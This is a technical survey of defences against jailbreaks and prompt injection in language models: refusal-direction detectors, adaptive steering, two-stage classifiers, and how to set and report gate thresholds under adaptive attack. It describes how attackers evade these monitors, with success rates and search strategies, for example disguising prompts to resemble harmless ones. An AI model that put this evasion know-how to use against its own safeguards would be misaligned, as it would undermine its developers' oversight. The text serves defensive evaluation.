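An attacker who lowers a score at one layer may leave traces at others. Derya and Sunar built a detector based on this idea after breaking JBShield. Their Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV) measures the cosine similarity between the hidden states of a prompt's last five tokens and the refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama 3 8B. The resulting 15 numbers are called the prompt's fingerprint.

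RTV then measures how unusual the fingerprint is. From 100 harmless and 100 plain harmful prompts, it learns the average fingerprint μ of each group and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the 15 numbers vary together. The distance of a new fingerprint f from a group is

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

With a single number instead of 15, this distance would be the number of standard deviations from the average. RTV computes the distance to each group and flags the prompt if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold, so it catches prompts that resemble neither group. Plain harmful requests pass, because RTV relies on the model to refuse them. That is reasonable for a well-trained model but would be a poor choice for Hermes 2 Pro, which refuses few harmful prompts on its own.

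Derya and Sunar tested RTV on 164 prompts from their attack on JBShield, along with 100 harmless and 100 plain harmful prompts, and got an AUROC of 0.99. With a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, RTV caught all 164 attacks and flagged seven of the 100 harmless prompts. The 95% Wilson interval for that false-alarm rate is about 3% to 14%. At a 1% false-alarm rate, RTV caught 133 attacks, or 81%. That 81% is a rough estimate, because 1% of the 200 harmless and plain harmful prompts is only two prompts.

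The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, which makes the false-alarm rate hard to apply elsewhere. RTV also caught all 50 attacks translated into Zulu and all 50 encoded in Base64. It may have detected the harmful content, or it may flag anything that looks unlike Alpaca and the English-language harmful prompts. Testing RTV on harmless questions in Zulu would help settle this, and a developer whose users write in many languages should run that test first.

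RTV did worse on attacks in fluent English. It caught 72% of 50 AutoDAN prompts and 58% of 50 PAIR prompts. JBShield caught 97% and 77%, but it had calibration examples from each type of attack.

Derya and Sunar also attacked RTV with full knowledge of its fingerprints, calibration data and threshold. Their two attacks, each tried on 100 prompts, succeeded 4% and 7% of the time. Their earlier attack had succeeded against JBShield up to 53.4% of the time. The stronger of the new attacks required the attacker to run 13 times as many search steps on average.

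The 7% result has a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 14%. The searches averaged 514.5 steps because most failed and ran close to the limit of 600, while the successful ones took only 181. Some requests therefore seem fairly easy to disguise from RTV, and an attacker could try many requests briefly instead of using all 600 steps on each. Both attacks tried to make prompts resemble the harmless group, although RTV passes prompts that resemble either group.

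Derya and Sunar argue that evasion is hard because the attacker has to suppress refusal while keeping the similarities typical of harmless prompts, and these goals conflict. The low success rates support that explanation. It is less clear how much the extra layers contribute, because layer 18 alone already caught 97.6% of the original attack prompts. Running the informed attack against a one-layer version would measure their contribution.

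### Steering by degrees

CAST applies either the full push or none. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the on-off decision with a push that depends on the hidden state:

h′ = h + λΔh

Here Δ is a learned matrix and λ sets the overall strength. The aim is for Δh to be almost zero on harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction r on harmful ones.

Sheng and colleagues construct Δ as the product of two matrices, Δ̃P. To find P, they collect hidden states from harmless prompts and identify the directions in which those states have almost no component. P is a projection matrix that keeps only these directions, so Ph is close to zero for a typical harmless prompt. They then fit Δ̃ so that Δ̃Ph comes as close as possible to r on harmful prompts.

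For example, suppose each hidden state is a pair of numbers (x, y), with y = 0 for harmless prompts and y = 2 for harmful ones. P discards x, and the fitted map returns (y/2)r, so steering adds nothing to a harmless state and the full vector r to a harmful one. If an attacker lowers y from 2 to 1, steering adds only r/2.

There is no θ in this formula, but there is still a cutoff. Suppose the model refuses once the push reaches some strength c. The push has strength λy/2, so the model refuses whenever

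y ≥ 2c/λ

Doubling λ halves the value of y at which refusal begins, as if the developer had lowered a threshold. A harmless prompt on a sensitive topic with a y of 0.8 might get an answer at one strength and a refusal at a higher one.

Real models shift to refusal over a range of steering strengths, but that range can be narrow. When Bosco and Srinivasan steered Mistral-7B with a fixed vector, attack success was 88% at strength 1, 39% at 1.5 and 15% at 2. At strength 3 it rose back to 78%, and some of the text became incoherent. Varying the strength therefore produces a steep transition instead of a sharp cutoff. Because weak steering can leave the answer intact, borderline harmless prompts may benefit, but so may disguised harmful ones.

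The same trade-off appears in a second setting. Real harmless states rarely have zero component in any direction, so Sheng and colleagues choose a share of the directions where the component is weakest and treat it as zero there. A larger share gives the map more directions for recognising harmful prompts, but it also lets more of each harmless state through.

The trade-off was mild in their tests, which used seven published types of jailbreak and the harmless questions from XSTest. "Always steered" means adding AlphaSteer's refusal vector to every prompt.

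| Model | Attacks stopped: CAST | AlphaSteer | always steered | XSTest answered: unsteered | CAST | AlphaSteer | always steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 91.9% | 100.0% | 92.4% | 90.0% | 91.2% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.3% | 97.3% | 100.0% | 97.2% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 71.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.0% | 98.2% | 99.4% | 82.0% | 76.4% | 79.2% | 6.0% |

AlphaSteer stopped almost as many attacks as constant steering and reduced compliance on XSTest by only 1 to 3 points. With CAST, by contrast, all three models scored zero on two sets of mathematics problems. Sheng and colleagues think CAST misclassified the problems as harmful prompts.

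Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, vary the strength in a different way. They add two vectors, one that pushes toward refusal and one that pushes toward compliance:

h′ = h + λ_r v_r + λ_c v_c

Each strength is a linear function of the prompt's position along a direction in the hidden state:

λ_r = w_r p_r + b_r

λ_c = w_c p_c + b_c

The position p_r measures how far the prompt lies along the refusal direction. Jailbreaks that lie further in the opposite direction need a stronger push to make the model refuse, so λ_r is larger for them. The position p_c measures how harmless the prompt looks, and prompts that look more harmless get a stronger push toward an answer. Zhao and colleagues fit these lines to data and then adjust them with a grid search, so they choose four numbers instead of θ.

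AdaSteer stopped 91.9% of attacks on Llama 3.1, 91.7% on Qwen2.5 and 85.9% on Gemma 2, averaged over seven types of jailbreak. Compliance on two sets of harmless but sensitive questions rose from 94.4% to 97.9% on Llama and from 86.3% to 92.8% on Gemma, but fell from 95.0% to 91.1% on Qwen. The push toward compliance can correct the model's own wrongful refusals, which a gate that only adds refusals can't do. But if an attacker makes a harmful prompt look harmless, AdaSteer may push the model toward answering it, whereas CAST would leave the model to respond as it was trained to.

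Both papers report large gains over CAST, but their results for CAST itself disagree. Zhao and colleagues found that CAST stopped 8% of attacks on Gemma 2 that used a role-play prompt called AIM, while Sheng and colleagues found that it stopped 91%. This discrepancy makes the size of either method's advantage hard to trust.

The main tests of both methods used attacks designed to bypass a model's safety training, not steering that varies by prompt. Some of these attacks search for prompts automatically, but a search aimed at AlphaSteer would look for harmful prompts that produce a small Δh. Until someone reports such a test, high defense success rates against published jailbreaks are no better evidence of robustness to adaptive attacks than they were for JBShield.

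### Adding a second check

A developer can set a low threshold on a first detector that uses little compute and act only if a stronger detector confirms the flag, as in Anthropic's two-stage classifiers. Requiring both detectors to flag an input adds misses, but the lower thresholds can prevent more misses than this requirement adds.

In the invented example, a single gate with a 1% false-alarm budget misses 25% of harmful prompts. Now suppose there are two such detectors with independent errors, each with θ = 1.28. Each one fires on 10% of harmless prompts and misses 4.3% of harmful ones. Together they give

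false-alarm rate = 10% × 10% = 1%

miss rate = 1 − 95.7% × 95.7% = 8.4%

The false-alarm rate is the same as for the single gate, and the miss rate is a third as high. Only about 10% of traffic reaches the second detector, which limits the extra computation.

The gain depends on the two detectors making independent errors. If the second detector always gave the same score as the first, it would confirm every false alarm, and the combined false-alarm rate would stay at 10%. The developer would have to raise the second threshold to 2.33 to bring the rate back to 1%, and the system would again miss 25% of harmful prompts.

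Adaptation reduces the benefit as well. The last two columns assume that an attacker can lower a score by 1.5.

| System with 1% false alarms | Misses, fixed prompts | Misses, first score lowered | Misses, both scores lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gate | 25% | 80% | n/a |
| Two independent detectors | 8.4% | 44% | 66% |

Attackers would naturally target the first detector, because a prompt that gets past it never reaches the second. A low first threshold therefore matters for security as well as accuracy.

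Cunningham and colleagues provide the most detailed production evidence. In their final system, a probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations throughout the exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The system refused only about one in 110 exchanges that the probe escalated. The second stage still uses the probe's score, so a strong signal from the probe can outweigh a weak one from the classifier. The system also checks the response as the model writes it, so an attacker who hides the request in the prompt must also hide the answer, which CAST's single check does not require.

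The probe and the classifier seem to make somewhat different errors. On a set of jailbreak attempts, the rank correlation between their scores was lower than between those of two separate classifiers, and averaging the two scores worked better than using either alone. But the calculation above depends mainly on whether false alarms are independent, which a developer would have to measure on harmless prompts.

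Anthropic invited people to attack the system and offered rewards for success. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, they found one serious vulnerability, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. No attack got answers to all eight. The rate of serious vulnerabilities was 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.009 for an earlier two-stage system and 0.019 for the previous generation.

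A rate based on a single discovery is very uncertain. If discoveries occur independently, the 95% interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the rates of both older systems. The result shows that serious attacks were hard to find, but it doesn't establish that the newest system is the most robust. Experts outside the reward programme also found attacks on the earlier two-stage system that worked across all the questions, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. Low discovery rates among paid volunteers may not apply to the most capable attackers.

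Kramár and colleagues run a second check only on prompts with intermediate probe scores. Their system passes prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Using Flash for 8% of prompts gave a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. This design saves computation, but it leaves the probe's highest-scoring false alarms in place because Flash never checks prompts above the upper threshold.

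A stronger model may still be an unreliable judge of disguised requests. Flash missed 20.7% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, and Pro itself missed 33.9%. If the same rewrites get past both stages, the second check can't make up for a lower threshold in the first.

### Choosing thresholds at random

Kramár and colleagues also tested choosing randomly between pairs of thresholds to control how many prompts go to the larger model. Suppose one pair sends 4% of prompts to the larger model and has a 3% error, while another sends 12% and has a 2% error. Choosing between the two pairs with a fair coin toss for each prompt sends 8% on average, with an expected error of 2.5%. Changing the odds gives any point on the straight line between the two pairs' results.

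A developer never needs to choose at random between two settings to get the lowest error on a given dataset. The error of a random mixture lies between the errors of the two settings, so at least one of them does as well as the mixture. Randomising helps only when the developer has to meet a cost limit that falls between the costs of two fixed settings.

This test used fixed prompts, so it doesn't show whether a random θ would still work against an attacker who can resend a borderline prompt.

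## Calibrating and reporting a threshold with the attacker included

A threshold chosen on fixed prompts can fail once attackers adapt to it, so the calibration has to include an attack. Some measurements are trustworthy only if the developer makes them before seeing the attack results.

1. Sort harmless prompts into groups and set a false-alarm budget for each.
2. On one split of the data, find the lowest θ that meets every budget, and pick a few higher values as further candidates.
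3. Freeze the whole system.
4. Attack it at each candidate θ, with attackers who know more and get more tries as the test goes on.
5. Plot the results for fixed prompts and adaptive attacks together, and choose the candidate with the lowest expected cost.
6. Test that candidate once against a kind of attack that played no part in the choice.

### Budgets and candidate thresholds

The groups should at least separate ordinary traffic from sensitive prompts. Long documents, harmless requests in jailbreak templates and prompts in other languages should also have their own groups if users send them.

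The chance of exceeding at least one budget grows with the number of groups. Suppose five groups each have their own threshold, and the developer is 95% confident that each threshold stays within its budget. If the samples are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds its budget can be as high as 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Raising the confidence to 99% per group lowers this limit to about 5%. With the order-statistics method described earlier, the higher confidence raises the minimum sample for a 1% budget from 299 to 459 harmless prompts per group.

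A single shared threshold doesn't need this correction. The developer computes a cutoff for each group and uses the highest as θ. Every budget holds if θ is high enough for the group that needs the highest cutoff, so only that group's sampling error can cause a failure.

Any θ above this minimum also meets the budgets, so the developer can use attack results to choose among candidate thresholds without weakening the guarantee for harmless users. Four or five candidates are probably enough, since each one needs its own attack.

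Closely related prompts should stay in the same split. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a defence against prompt injection that subtracts a fixed vector from the hidden states of any text a tool returns. The defence has no gate, so it offers no evidence about θ, but its test design is unusually careful. Even so, 12 of the 52 test prompts for one type of attack differed from a development template only in capitalization or a single whitespace character. Russinovich noticed the overlap after the test and reported it instead of dropping the prompts.

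### Freezing the system

A prompt's score depends on the model's weights, the chat template, the layer and the pooling rule. The response also depends on the refusal vector and its strength. If any of these changes between attacks, the developer can't tell whether θ caused a difference in attack success. The judge and the maximum response length also need to stay fixed because they determine what counts as a success.

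Freezing the system also stops the developer from tuning it on the test data. Russinovich did all tuning on development data, wrote down the settings, and then ran each final test once. One alternative configuration looked better in every development comparison but lost in its single final test.

It also helps to decide in advance how to interpret the results. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) does this in a protocol for testing defences that check an AI agent's actions. It treats near-zero success by a strong, optimised attack as evidence that these defences improve on earlier ones, and high success as showing that the reported numbers don't measure security. A gate's developer could write down the attack success rate at which they would replace the score instead of moving θ.

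### Attackers of increasing strength

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defence. The originally reported attack success rate was near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

They distinguish attackers who see only the model's text, attackers who also see scores or probabilities, and attackers with full access to the model. For a gate, it makes sense to add people who only copy published jailbreaks:

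| Attacker | Knows about the gate | Learns from each try |
|---|---|---|
| Copies published jailbreaks | Nothing | Nothing |
| Revises after each reply | At most that it exists | The response |
| Sees scores | How it works | The response and the trigger score |
| Has full access | Everything, including θ and the refusal vector | Everything inside the model |

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) uses an attacker of the second kind, a separate language model that writes a prompt, reads the reply and revises the prompt. This attacker is realistic for an online service because it needs no access to the model's internals and its prompts read like ordinary conversation. If the developer publishes the model and the gate, it is realistic to assume that the attacker has full access to both.

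Attackers can do much better when they know about the defence. Nasr and colleagues found that one defence, MELON, failed 76% of the time against an attacker who didn't know about it and 95% of the time against one who did. They also tested four prompt-injection detectors against an attacker who could see each detector's score, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. Many of the successful prompts contained nothing obviously harmful, and Nasr and colleagues conclude that the detectors could not have caught them without many more false alarms. If so, lowering the threshold would not have helped much.

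Automated attacks can miss weaknesses that people find. On a subset of these tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 entrants in a competition collectively succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies use human testers and tell them how the defence works.

They also give attackers a lot of computing power, and argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. That is a sensible standard for security, but to choose θ, a developer also needs to know how attackers' success grows with effort. The test should therefore record success after one, ten and 100 tries, and so on.

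Russinovich gives an example of a graded test. The results below are for gpt-oss-20b. In a tool hijack, the attacker gets the model to call a tool the attacker chose. In parameter manipulation, the model makes a legitimate call but fills in a value the attacker supplied.

| Attacker | Success, undefended | Success, defended |
|---|---|---|
| Replays attacks from a public contest | 128 of 2,052 | 0 of 2,052 |
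| Tries 24 wordings, tool hijack | not measured | 3 of 18 |
| Tries 24 wordings, parameter manipulation | 18 of 18 | 13 of 18 |
| Rewrites the attack over six rounds | 67.3% | 17.5% |
| Rebuilds the vector from the published method | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Has the exact vector | 22 of 52 | 2 of 52 |

The attacker with the exact vector did far worse than the one who only tried 24 wordings of a parameter manipulation. This doesn't show that knowledge is useless to attackers, because the attacks that used the vector could only add a suffix, and the results in the last two rows are for tool hijacks. When Russinovich aimed similar attacks at parameter manipulation, they did no better than plain injections, which Russinovich attributes to how the attacks were built. A real attacker who has the vector can also try the 24 wordings, so a developer should give each attacker all the methods of the less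 informed ones and count a request as lost if any method works.

The developer has to rerun the attack for each candidate θ, because a search that stops once it gets past one threshold doesn't show how much lower the score could have gone. A prompt that gets a harmful answer while scoring below one threshold will also get past any higher one, so the developer should replay it at every higher candidate. Otherwise, chance differences between searches could make a lower threshold look worse than a higher one.

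### Choosing from the two curves

The static and adaptive curves have the same false-alarm rates, so any gap between them comes from the attack. In the invented example, an attacker who lowers harmful scores by 1.5 cuts the detection rate from 75% to 20% at a 1% false-alarm rate.

It might seem obvious that the developer should respond by lowering θ. The cost rule gives a different answer. Let d be the distance between the average harmful and harmless scores, and let k be the ratio from the cost rule, (1 − π)C_FP / (πC_FN). The likelihood ratio at score s is e^(ds − d²/2). Setting it equal to k and solving for s gives the best threshold:

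θ = d/2 + (ln k)/d

An attack that reduces d lowers the first term, because harmful prompts now have lower scores. If k is greater than 1, it also raises the second term, because any given score is now weaker evidence of harm. With one harmful prompt in a thousand, the results are:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Harmful prompts | Best θ | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Expected cost per prompt | Cost with no gate |
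|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fixed | 2.27 | 23% | 1.2% | 0.035 | 0.100 |
| 100 | Adapted | 2.28 | 78% | 1.1% | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | Fixed | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.134 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | Adapted | 0.75 | 23% | 23% | 0.453 | 1.000 |

When a miss counts as much as 100 false alarms, the attack barely changes the best threshold, but it cuts the share of expected loss that the gate prevents from 65% to about 10%. A stronger attack would raise the best threshold. If the attacker could lower scores by 2, the best θ would be 2.80, and the gate would prevent only about 1% of the expected loss.

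When a miss counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, the best threshold falls by half. The result differs from the first case because of what the developer would do if the score carried no information. In the first case, refusing nobody gives an expected loss of 0.100 per prompt and refusing everybody gives 0.999, so the best policy moves toward never refusing as the score gets less informative. In the second, the two policies have almost the same expected loss, so the best θ stays near the midpoint between the two groups, which the attack has lowered.

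So lowering the threshold isn't always the right response to an attack. Lowering θ worked on Falcon-Mamba because the attacked prompts still scored well above ordinary harmless ones. In the invented example, the two groups' scores overlap, so lowering θ adds many false alarms for each extra detection.

A limit on false alarms may rule out the lowest-cost threshold. A θ of 0.75 would flag 23% of ordinary harmless prompts and, if sensitive prompts follow N(1.5,1) as before, 77% of those. A developer who allows at most 1% false alarms on ordinary prompts has to set θ at 2.33, which raises the expected cost under attack from 0.453 to 0.81. That increase roughly measures how much a better score would be worth.

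The table assumes that every harmful prompt comes from an attacker who adapts and can lower the score by exactly 1.5. If only a fifth of the prompts do, the best θ in the 1,000 case is 1.35 instead of 0.75. This share should reflect how much damage the prompts do as well as how many there are. Suppose the average miss is still as bad as 1,000 false alarms, but missing an adapting attacker's prompt does four times as much damage as missing any other. Those prompts then account for half of the damage, and the best θ is 1.10.

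The chosen candidate will tend to look slightly better than it is, because the developer picked it partly for its good results in a noisy test. This is one reason to confirm it on a new kind of attack. If the developer used padding and suffixes to choose θ, the confirmation could use role-play or human testers. A poor result belongs in the report. If the developer changes θ in response, that attack becomes calibration data, and the new threshold needs to be confirmed on another kind of attack.

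### Measurement traps

The budget rule uses only harmless prompts, so it can't tune θ to known attacks, but a developer can still tune the probe, the pooling rule or the steering strength to them. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed benchmark. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time on the same benchmark's tasks.

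Incoherent responses are another source of error. When Bosco and Srinivasan ran their version of CAST on Falcon-Mamba, the judge recorded 100% attack success for three kinds of jailbreak, but only 9.5% of the responses were coherent. The steering had mostly turned the text into repetition, which the judge classified as compliance. Counting it as refusal would have been just as misleading, because steering strong enough to make every response incoherent would then look like a perfect defence.

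The error also affects harmless prompts. In another of their experiments, one steering method had an attack success rate of 17.5% and refused 43.3% of harmless prompts. Doubling the steering strength raised attack success to 100% and reduced over-refusal to zero, but only 17.1% of responses were coherent. Someone who saw only the over-refusal rate would have thought the stronger steering was better for users.

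It is therefore best to count incoherent responses separately. The coherence test needs a stated definition, because when Bosco and Srinivasan compared two automatic screens on 750 responses, the screens gave different results for 12% of them.

Testing with a low token limit can understate attack success. When Bosco and Srinivasan tested their gate on Falcon-Mamba against a jailbreak that dictates how the answer begins, attack success was 5.0% at the usual limit of 64 tokens and 17.5% at 256. On role-play attacks, it rose from 30.0% to 55.0%. The model often gave a disclaimer first and began to comply only after the first 64 tokens.

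Part of that rise may come from the judge counting incoherent responses as successes. At 256 tokens, the first attack produced 35 recorded successes in 200 responses, but only 21 of the 200 were coherent, so at least 14 of the successes were incoherent. Some of those may still have contained usable instructions before they broke down, so someone would have to read them to know how much harmful content they contained.

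Of the steering strengths Bosco and Srinivasan tried, none both stopped the attacks and kept the text coherent at 256 tokens. Changing θ would not help either, because the gate ran before the response began.

The same error can make an undefended model look safe. Russinovich tested gpt-oss-20b with a limit of 768 tokens per turn, then with 4,096. Among the undefended cases that the shorter limit had cut off, the attack success rate rose from 15.6% to 51.1%. On Qwen3-30B, which reasons at length before it acts, the shorter limit reduced the completion rate for ordinary tasks from 87.5% to 41.1%, with no attack or defence involved. A test's token limit should be at least as high as the one real users get.

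A judge that reads only the start of a response creates a similar problem. When Bosco and Srinivasan removed a refusal direction from RWKV-6, a keyword check on the first 200 characters recorded 28.3% attack success, while Llama Guard, which read the full responses, recorded 54.7%. Many responses opened with an apology and then complied. But model-based judges can also be fooled, as the disagreement over Mistral showed. Because of this risk, Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

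### When to recalibrate

Any update to the model's weights can change the scores, so the old θ may no longer mean the same thing. The developer should retrain or at least recheck the probe, recompute the budgets and rerun the attacks. Replaying saved attack prompts is not enough, since they may fail only because the attacker tuned them to the old model.

The steering also needs checking. When Bosco and Srinivasan chose layers for Falcon3-Mamba by the rule they had used for Falcon-Mamba and applied the same strength, only 65.5% of the steered responses were coherent. Formatting can matter too. They initially found that steering had no effect at two places in RWKV-6, then traced this to a missing chat template.

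An update can also change the best θ without changing any scores. If the new model refuses more harmful prompts on its own, the average miss does less damage, so the cost rule gives a higher threshold.

Changes in traffic are easier to overlook because nobody has touched the system. In one of Russinovich's tests on Qwen3-30B, the defended model completed 45.1% of harmless tasks under a strict standard on development data and 21.1% on test data, with identical settings. Tasks that involved writing a message, which the defence affected most, made up 26% of the development set and 60% of the test set. Reweighting the test set to match the development mix raised the result to about 31%. A new product feature could change the mix of real prompts in a similar way.

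A developer can watch for this by tracking how often the gate fires. With θ at 2.27 in the invented example, 10,000 prompts should produce about 125 flags, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 160. If a batch of that size produces more than 160, the developer has good reason to review a sample of the flagged prompts and recompute the false-alarm rate for each group.

The same count is almost useless for detecting attackers. If every harmful prompt in the batch came from someone who could lower the score by 1.5, the number of flags would fall from about 125 to 119, well within normal variation. Adaptive tests therefore need their own schedule. It seems reasonable to repeat them after every model update, whenever someone publishes a way past the gate, and at regular intervals in between.

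### What a report should state

A reader needs enough detail to tell what the threshold costs harmless users and which attackers it stops. At a minimum, a report should give:

- the model version, prompt template, layers, pooling rule, steering vector and strength
- the value of θ, the rule and data behind it, and whether the developer had seen any attack results when choosing it
- the false-alarm rate for each group of harmless prompts, with the number of prompts, and the refusal rates with and without the gate
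- the detection rate at several thresholds, for both fixed prompts and adaptive attacks
- what each attacker knew, could change and could see, and the success rate after different numbers of tries
- how often the gate fired under attack, separately from how often the attacker got a harmful answer
- the maximum response length, the share of incoherent responses, the judge, and how often people agreed with it
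- the result on the attack that played no part in choosing θ

A default threshold is acceptable if the report identifies it as one. Tran and colleagues, for example, state that they set their barrier's threshold to zero "for simplicity", so readers know that another value might work better.

A report with room for only two numbers should give the false-alarm rate on real traffic and the success rate of the strongest attack tested, both measured at the same θ.
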